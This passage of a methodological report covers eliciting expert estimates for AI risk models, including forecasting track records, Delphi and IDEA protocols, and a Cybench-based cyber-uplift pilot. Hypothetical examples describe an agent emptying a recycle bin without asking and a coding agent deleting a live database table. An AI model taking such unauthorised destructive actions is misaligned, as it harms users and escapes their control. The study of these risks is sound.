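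The Brier score is much less useful for rare events, which matter most in risk models. Suppose that each of many companies has a 1% chance per year of a serious accident with an agent. One expert estimates the chance at 1% and another at 0.1%. In a risk model, the expected losses based on their estimates would differ tenfold, but their average Brier scores would differ by less than 0.0001. It would take about 2,000 companies to distinguish the better expert's lead from chance. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about 1,000.

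### Forecasts of what AI can do

The largest test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By 2025, when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The table gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

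| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities give Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. The four misses probably had one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than they did.

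Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The group's median was much more accurate than the typical individual, though there was no good evidence that it beat the trend either. An analyst should therefore calculate a trend before asking a panel when a capability will arrive, and require the panel to explain any departure from it.

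Participants in the biosecurity study made a more worrying error. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems with laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030. Within months, the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. Some of this progress had probably happened before anyone tested for it. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio writes that models had begun to surpass experts a year earlier, which its own researchers had not expected.

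The experts also estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI then did match the top team, but when the Institute later asked 77 forecasters about a very similar event, their median was again 0.3%. The two groups and the wording differed somewhat, so this isn't a clean test. But many elicitation questions about AI ask for conditional estimates like these, and the result raises the possibility that experts who predict a fivefold increase in risk if AI gains a capability would raise their estimates much less once it does.

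*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. In late 2025, they predicted the best score an AI model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The best model had scored 0% on such problems in the paper that introduced the test, *LiveCodeBench Pro*. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

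The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% meant about two problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts were clearly wrong about the score, but 5 out of 15 has a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 58%, so it is less clear how wrong they were about the model's underlying ability.

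The second LEAP result concerns agents. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts of the longest such horizon by the end of 2026. The survey opened on 20 April with a starting value of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implied that the horizon would double in about seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts cannot be scored until the year ends, but most of the predicted increase had occurred within three weeks of the survey opening.

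The AI Digest forecasters did better. The table shows the best scores when they answered, their median forecasts for the end of 2025, and the results, according to Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
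| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters knew AI well, were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress, which may be why they came closer than the other panels. They also had a shorter period to predict. Their largest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark SaferAI used in its pilot. After reading the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI suspects that the forecasters neglected the trend and overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores on a hacking test.

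### Forecasts of what AI changes in practice

Randomised trials show a different kind of error. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 experienced programmers who completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that could edit files and run commands by itself.

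The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. The researchers also gave experts in machine learning and economics a detailed description of the study and an incentive to forecast accurately. The machine learning experts forecast a 38% reduction and the economists 39%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). Even after the trial, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

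Starting in August 2025, METR, where Becker and colleagues work, repeated the experiment with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. The experts in 2025 may therefore have been wrong mainly about the timing. Similarly, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, now thinks its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 was too high for that date but about right for the end of the year.

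The other trial took place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to learn procedures that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models, with safety classifiers switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, four completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

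The result surprised most of the people who had forecast it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table shows their median forecasts for the three core tasks and the ratio between them.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
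|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, which is true of the success rates but not of the uplift as a ratio. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, whereas the virologists' imply an increase of a third, which is closer to the actual result and to the later pooled estimate. In a risk model that multiplies a baseline by an uplift factor, the virologists' medians would have given a better factor but a baseline more than four times too high. However, the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them.

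The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but the trial had too few successes to show that they also overestimated the factor by which AI helps. There were only nine successes in total, and the 95% interval for that factor on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3.

The success rate was low partly because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it helped.

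After learning the result, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a success rate of 7% with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026.

### Too low on tests, too high in practice?

Most of these panels underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and both trials found that experts overestimated how much AI would help people do real work. The belief that a test captures what experts do could explain both errors. Someone who believes this about a virology test will think that AI is far from passing it, and that passing it would change a great deal. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities shortly before the laboratory trial found so little benefit.

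There are several exceptions, though. The AI Digest forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and overestimated AI's performance on a third. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025 against a forecast of $16 billion. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades public statements, includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test, by the end of the year. The best score was about 37%.

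OpenAI's biological risk level seems to be another exception, since forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the company would raise it. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated uplift. But the risk level reflects a company's judgement of what its model could do, while Hong and colleagues measured what novices did with AI, so both could change in the same year without contradicting each other.

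If the pattern is real, how much it distorts an estimate depends on the question. An expert who estimates the risk in 2028 may think that a dangerous capability is further away than it is and also exaggerate its effect, and the two errors could partly cancel. SaferAI's questions state the capability and ask only about its effect, so no error about timing would offset an exaggeration. That is a reason to check such answers against uplift trials where they exist, but not to reduce every estimate by a fixed factor. In both trials a person had to get useful help out of the AI and then act on it. An agent that carries out an attack by itself would need much less from a person, so experts might exaggerate its effect less, or even underestimate it.

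### How little of the record concerns agents

Only five of the resolved questions in these studies are clearly about agents, and all five come from the AI Digest survey. Four are about the survey's benchmarks other than FrontierMath, and the fifth is about OpenAI's risk level for model autonomy. None was about how often an agent would act outside its task in normal use, or how often attackers would succeed with an agent's help. So a developer who has to allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" under the EU's Code of Practice has almost nothing similar to cite, and should probably choose a wide safety margin.

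Other questions about real harm are still unresolved, and some will take longer to score than they seem to. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts to forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's figure for 2026 will be available long before 2030, but until 2030 nobody can be sure which forecast to compare it with. Analysts who want a track record sooner can add a few unconditional questions about events that will be settled within a year.

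## Running a Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the questions separately, and a facilitator shares their answers and reasons with the group anonymously. This is meant to keep the answers based on what the experts know. In a meeting, people drift towards the first number they hear and hesitate to contradict a senior colleague.

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early RAND study that used a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback in between, to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Seven specialists took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 after five questionnaires. Nobody knows whether the correct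 number was near that range.

### From briefing to revision

The facilitator starts by sending every expert the same briefing, with a description of the agent, the test results and the exact wording of the questions. Otherwise two experts may disagree only because one of them has read the test transcripts. The briefing should not contain anyone's estimate, because the experts would then start from that number.

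Each expert then answers alone and gives reasons in writing. Working alone stops the first or loudest speaker from setting the range of answers. It also leaves a record of what the experts thought before they influenced each other, which the analyst will need later. The reasons are as important as the numbers, because an expert who sees only that others answered higher cannot tell whether they know something he or she doesn't.

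Next, the facilitator summarises the answers and reasons without attributing them. Anonymity reduces the influence of high-status panellists and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. On a small panel, everyone can guess who wrote a comment that mentions the developer's internal tests, so the facilitator may have to reword such comments. Facilitators can steer a panel by leaving out an inconvenient argument. Sending the full comments along with the summary makes this harder.

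The experts then revise their answers or keep them. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) has to defend or reconsider it. This rule draws out the reasons of people who may know something the others don't. But it also makes agreeing less work, because an expert who moves into the middle half no longer has to write anything. It is fairer to ask everyone for a reason, and to ask those in the middle to respond to the best argument from either end.

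### An example with an AI agent

Suppose seven experts estimate how often an agent that tidies cloud storage will destroy something valuable. It never did so in 1,000 test runs. After the first round, an expert who answered 10 receives this feedback sheet.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | In 100,000 runs on customers' accounts, how many will permanently delete a file the user wanted to keep? |
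| Your answer | 10 |
| All answers | 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 150, 2,000 |
| Median and middle half | 20 (5 to 150) |
| Reasons for low answers | There were no such deletions in the tests. The agent has to ask before it empties the recycle bin. |
| Reasons for high answers | In two tests, the agent tried to empty the bin without asking and failed only because the folder was locked. The test accounts were small, and on larger ones it may lose track of its instructions. It deletes duplicates constantly. |
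| Clarification | Deleting a duplicate does not count if another copy survives. |
| Facilitator's check | The test logs confirm both attempts to empty the bin. |

An answer of 2,000 implies about 20 deletions in the 1,000 test runs, so the duplicates evidently led that expert to answer a different question. Without a second round, this misreading would have gone into the risk model and, if the analyst had averaged the answers, raised the result from 38 to 318.

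In the second round, the answers are 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 100 and 150. The expert who had misread the question now says 100. The four who had given the lowest answers multiply them by between 2.5 and 5, because they had not known about the attempts to empty the bin. The expert who said 150 sees no reason to change. The median is now 50, and the middle half of the answers runs from 20 to 100.

A Delphi study can improve an estimate like this mainly by correcting misunderstandings and sharing evidence among the experts. If the sheet had shown only the median and the range, the expert who estimated 2,000 would probably still have lowered their estimate, but the others would have had no reason to raise theirs.

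### When to stop

The analyst should choose a stopping rule before the first round. A consensus rule ends the study when the experts agree closely enough, for instance when the top of the middle half of their estimates is no more than five times the bottom. In the example, that ratio fell from 30 to 5, so the study would end after two rounds. A stability rule ends the study when the answers change little between rounds, for instance when the median changes by less than a quarter. The median in the example rose from 20 to 50, so there would be a third round.

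Stability is usually a better stopping rule than consensus. A median that has just more than doubled may still change. A consensus rule also works badly when disagreement persists. If three experts say 5 because they trust the agent to ask for permission, and four say 200 because they don't, the facilitator can only keep sending questionnaires until somebody gives in or leaves. Under a stability rule, the facilitator stops, reports both views, and suggests that someone test whether the agent reliably asks.

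Dropout can make a panel appear to agree more even if nobody changes their mind. If the two experts with the highest second-round answers left the example panel, the median would fall from 50 to 30. The analyst should therefore compare rounds using only the people who answered both. Answers can also look stable because the experts are tired, so the form should require them to confirm an old answer rather than leave it in place.

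Experts' estimates normally converge during a Delphi study. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most of RAND's experiments, a wide first-round spread narrowed with every round. But estimates can converge without becoming more accurate as a group. Suppose each expert learns nothing and just moves halfway towards the group's average. The spread halves, but the average stays the same and is just as wrong as before. After three such revisions, the spread is an eighth of what it was, and an analyst who mistook it for the uncertainty would report far too narrow a range. Agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the experts had good reasons for changing their estimates, so the published results should include the first-round answers and the written comments.

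RAND also published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps for informal exploration. Answering this criticism requires experiments that compare the accuracy of Delphi panels with that of ordinary groups, because convergence alone does not show that a panel is accurate.

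### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a large Delphi study. A team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 people about 24 types of AI risk, in three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

The team invited 826 people who were in its database or recommended by other participants, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or signed up through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried than their colleagues. Of those who gave their region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the panel probably had little inside knowledge of unreleased agents.

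Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is good retention for such a demanding survey, and it may have helped that many participants became co-authors of the paper. People rated only the risks they claimed to know about, on average eight or nine of the 24. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming the world adds no further AI-specific safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming it makes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing the risk. An expert who answered everything would have given more than 300 numbers in the first round.

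### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale covered ten areas of harm, and "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The study acknowledges that these levels may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to picture.

The experts' comments show how much room for interpretation the catastrophic threshold left. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceeded the threshold of $20 billion a year, having apparently spread the $100 billion over five years. Another calculated that it would also be a catastrophe if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The same expert asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. Such a loss fit no level, because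 the team had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts but had not raised the upper limit of the level below.

The scale therefore fails the clairvoyant test, and a 20% chance of catastrophe in this study is very different from a 20% chance of a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments used different forecasters, so the definition may not explain the whole difference in estimates.

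### The results closest to AI agents

No category was specifically about autonomous agents. These three come nearest, with the panel's average probability of catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | Experts in the area | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
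| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

In a fourth category, 109 experts assessed risks from several AI systems interacting. The estimates for all 24 risks, including this one, stayed above 5% even with mitigations, and 18 reached at least 10% under business as usual.

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the panel's average. They would shrink if the team recruited more people, even if the experts remained just as uncertain about the future. The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. An average of about 21.5% could come from a panel where everyone says roughly that, or from one where four-fifths say 7% and the rest say 80%. According to the study, experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

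The 18 risks also should not be combined into one overall probability, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the study warns against reading its results this way.

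MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". This claim relies heavily on the 10% figure, but in a footnote to the paper, the team describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and notes that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

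### What changed between rounds

Before revising their ratings, the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, the written comments, and a summary of those comments. On the sample sheet for conflicting goals, an AI system had written the summary, and the twelve original comments were available below it. The summary mentioned that some experts thought AI had no goals of its own. One expert objected that a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's live database is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's, whatever one thinks about its inner life. The exchange showed that the experts disagreed about what the question meant, which an average of their ratings would not have shown.

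Some experts, but not all, changed their ratings after reading others' comments. One first rated schools and universities minimally vulnerable to interacting AI systems, then highly vulnerable. The overall change in ratings isn't in the paper's text but could be calculated from the public data. Experts received forms with their earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but makes it hard to tell whether they deliberately kept an answer or skipped the question.

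The team rejected a stability rule as harder to explain. For the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the team defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with more than 60% on the median itself (the supplement gives 50%). Of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, against 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The team concluded that experts agreed most about the extremes. This is probably partly an artefact, because a median at the top of the scale requires at least half the answers to be there.

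The team set no consensus threshold for the probabilities of harm and reported average distributions. That was sensible, because forcing agreement would have hidden the disagreement about catastrophe.

### From a broad rating to a risk parameter

A risk modeller can't turn the 21% for cyberattacks and weapons into the probability that an attack succeeds. The estimate covers malware, biological weapons and military drones, and specifies neither the attackers nor the AI system they use. Even for a single type of attack, 24 attempts with a 1% chance of success each and 2,400 attempts with a 0.01% chance each both give about a 21% chance of at least one success, so the modeller can't tell from the total whether to worry about a few capable groups or many less capable ones. Nobody estimated the same risk without AI, so the modeller can't calculate uplift either.

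The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities seems more useful because it suggests that mitigations would remove over two-fifths of the risk. However, a developer cannot use the figure to estimate how much a particular safeguard would help, because the team deliberately left the mitigations vague and each expert may have imagined different ones. One participant also wondered how much of the reduction in such answers came from a preference for round numbers.

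Broad ratings are better suited to deciding which scenarios to model first. Even then, the ranking is rough, because the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, and a different set of specialists rated each one and may have been especially concerned about their own field. The comments may be more useful to a modeller than the scores. The deleted database table, for example, is a concrete failure, and an analyst can ask how often it would occur per run.

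A broad estimate, like a direct question about the total, could also be used to check a detailed model, but only if the estimate and the model use the same definition of harm. Asking the panel a new question would therefore be better than borrowing a figure from this study.

### Time and cost

The three rounds took about three months, and the results appeared seven months after the last round. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work, but the paper gives no budget. If each of the 214 people who finished spent two hours per round, they contributed almost 1,300 hours in total.

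A study of a few risk parameters can be much smaller. Suppose ten experts each spend three hours on the briefing and first answers, then one hour on each of two later rounds. At $200 an hour, their time costs $10,000. The facilitator's work probably costs more, since it includes writing and piloting the questions, checking the evidence that experts cite, and preparing the feedback. If each round takes two weeks to answer and one week to process, three rounds take nine weeks, plus perhaps a month of preparation. A developer may well release a new version of the agent in that time, so the questions should specify the version. If important new evidence appears between rounds, the facilitator should tell all the experts at the same time.

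## Running the IDEA protocol

Under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts talk to each other, whereas in a Delphi study they read each other's reasons in a facilitator's summary. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed instructions. The method grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Researchers later tested the full protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. SaferAI chose the protocol for both the Cybench pilot and the ransomware panel.

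As in Delphi, experts in IDEA first answer separately, but one open discussion replaces the repeated questionnaires. Each expert then makes a final estimate in private. The experts use the discussion to settle what the question means, test each other's reasoning and share evidence, not to reach a consensus. The study ends after two rounds even if they still disagree, so it needs no stopping rule.

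Open discussion brings back some of the pressure to conform that Delphi's anonymity removes. Because the second estimate is private, experts who only pretended to agree with a confident speaker can still write down what they think. But privacy doesn't help if the speaker has convinced them of something false.

### From first answers to final estimates

Hemming and colleagues start with a group call, which they consider vital. Many experts distrust putting numbers on opinions, so the organisers explain that they would rather have data but that the data do not exist. They also go through the questions. From then until the discussion, the experts may consult any source and talk to anyone except each other. They have about two weeks to submit their first answers, and the organisers should allow another week or two for latecomers.

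The guide recommends holding back background data until after this round, because experts may anchor on any figure they see. For AI agents, though, the question should include the agent's test results, because experts have almost nothing to go on without them. Historical success rates could still come later, unless the question is about uplift and everyone needs the same baseline.

The analyst then checks the answers for mistakes, such as a best guess in the box for the lowest value or 0.3 where the form wanted 30%, and asks the expert before correcting anything. For each question, the experts receive a graph of everyone's estimates under codenames. The facilitator picks the questions where the estimates differ most and asks what could make the true value as high or as low as some experts think. The discussion can take place by email, on a call or in a workshop. Email is cheap and suits busy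 people, but it can leave disagreements unresolved.

In one of the guide's examples, discussion greatly improved a group's estimate of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts first answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates, including the one who had answered so high, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Deleting the high answer would have helped about as much, but an analyst cannot know in advance whether an expert who gives an outlying answer has misread the question or knows something the others don't. Hemming and colleagues therefore remove an outlying answer only if it is plainly impossible.

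After the second round, the analyst leaves out anyone who answered only in the first round and combines the others' second estimates, usually as a simple average. The experts see the result before it is final, and the report shows each person's second estimate next to the combined one.

A study with up to 20 or 30 questions takes two to six weeks, plus two weeks to four months of preparation. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 experts, although the research they cite found only minor gains beyond 6 to 12.

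### The four-part question

Under IDEA, experts give four numbers for each quantity. For the earlier question about 100 groups that each attack a company of 200 people, the form might read:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest number of groups that would succeed, on average?
2. Realistically, what is the highest number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true average lies between your lowest and highest numbers?

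Experts give the limits before the best guess because those who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when setting the limits. Starting with the limits makes them think about how the answer could be extreme. The word "realistically" in the questions discourages useless limits such as 0 and 100. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, and people who give such a figure rarely believe that.

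Elicitors more commonly fix the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for a range that the expert is 80% sure of. People usually make such ranges too narrow. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested whether experts do better if they choose the range first and then rate their confidence in it. In three studies with 21, 24 and 34 participants, health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates.

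In two of the studies, the four-part question appeared to reduce overconfidence compared with a fixed confidence level. The effect was moderate, at 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so it could be anything from negligible to large. Across all three studies, 80% ranges still contained the true value only 68.1% of the time. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, the ranges would have had to be almost 30% wider to reach 80%. An analyst who uses the four-part question should therefore expect ranges that are somewhat too narrow, particularly on a subject as unfamiliar as AI agents.

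The fourth part makes little sense for a single event, such as an AI agent causing a blackout in 2027. An expert can say that the probability is between 1% and 5%, but adding "I am 70% sure that it is in that range" assigns a probability to a probability, and nothing that happens in 2027 could test it. Hemming and colleagues therefore ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates in such cases. The fourth part does work for most of the parameters in a misuse model, because they are rates or counts.

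The form should also define "best guess", because IDEA does not. SaferAI treats it as the mode, the single most likely value. Suppose an expert thinks between 10 and 100 gangs will use a certain attack, with a best guess of 20. If 20 is the mode and the limits are absolute, the distribution SaferAI uses for counts has a mean of (10 + 4 × 20 + 100) / 6, or about 32. If the expert meant 20 as the mean, the mean in the risk model is almost 60% too high.

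### Putting ranges on a common scale

Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that nobody can compare directly. Hemming and colleagues convert them all to the same level, usually 80% or 90%, by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here B is the expert's best guess, L and U are the expert's lowest and highest values, C is the expert's confidence, and S is the common confidence level.

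Suppose an expert puts the success probability of a step at 40%, with a range from 30% to 55% and 60% confidence. Rescaling the range to 80% confidence multiplies the distance between the best guess and each limit by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 40 − 10 × 1.33, or about 27%, and the upper limit becomes 40 + 15 × 1.33, or 60%. A colleague with the same best guess gives a range from 25% to 62% and is 90% confident. Rescaled to 80%, this wider range also becomes roughly 27% to 60%, so the two experts agree almost exactly.

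This formula is an approximation. If the first expert's uncertainty followed a normal curve on each side of the best guess, the 80% range would run from 25% to 63%. Hemming and colleagues use the simpler version because its main purpose is to make the graphs comparable, and experts can change the rescaled range in the second round if they feel it misrepresents them.

The approximation can be badly wrong for very small probabilities. Suppose an expert thinks that an agent deletes a customer's backups in 0.01% of runs, with a range from 0.001% to 0.1% and 60% confidence. The formula gives a lower limit below zero, which the analyst would raise to zero, implying that the agent might never delete backups. Applying the same formula to the logarithms is probably better. The 80% range then runs from about 0.0005% to 0.2%, which preserves the expert's view that the estimate could be wrong by a similar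 factor in either direction.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI's pilot was much quicker than the exercise in the guide. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues invited twenty people who knew both cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two had to leave after the first hour. Of the seven who finished, SaferAI excluded two because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question.

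In the scenario, a criminal group has used targeted phishing emails to get into the systems of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group now needs working malware. The experts estimated only the probability that this step succeeds, assuming that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to a language model. They started from a baseline of 25% without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in a separate study.

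The experts then considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, assuming for each one that it was the hardest task the model could solve. They spent 15 minutes on each task: seven and a half reading a description and writing down an estimate, five discussing it in one of two groups, and two and a half revising it. SaferAI had placed colleagues in different groups, and each group included people from both the public and private sectors.

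The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% for models of that time and at 40% to 65% for a model that could solve all of Cybench. The second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. The table shows averages calculated from the published final answers of the five experts who gave an estimate for every task, three in group A and two in group B.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All five |
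|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (analysing a malicious script) | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools (exploiting a memory error) | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| Unbreakable (getting round input filters) | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (escaping a restricted environment) | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF (getting past a web firewall) | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

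For the hardest task, the overall average is 58%, but no expert gave a figure close to it. Both members of group B said 38%, and everyone in group A said 70% or 75%. Group A thought such a model would almost triple the criminals' chance of success, while group B thought it would raise that chance by half.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that capture-the-flag tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought that few criminals would know how to make full use of a model. Both arguments are reasonable, and a better benchmark score would not show which is right.

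### How two groups reached two answers

The experts may have disagreed from the start, or each group may have settled on its own view during discussion. The published answers suggest that discussion contributed to the difference. Before the experts had discussed any task, the estimates in group A ranged from 27% to 35%, and those in group B were 25%, 25.5% and 75%. The expert who said 75% lowered the estimate to 30% after the discussion, which suggests that the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding.

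On the second task, every first answer in group A (35% to 55%) was higher than every first answer in group B (25% to 30%). The groups had discussed only one task by then. If seven people with fixed opinions were divided at random, they would split this cleanly about 6% of the time, so chance could explain the result. But on the last task, one member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a challenge was to how closely it resembled a real network.

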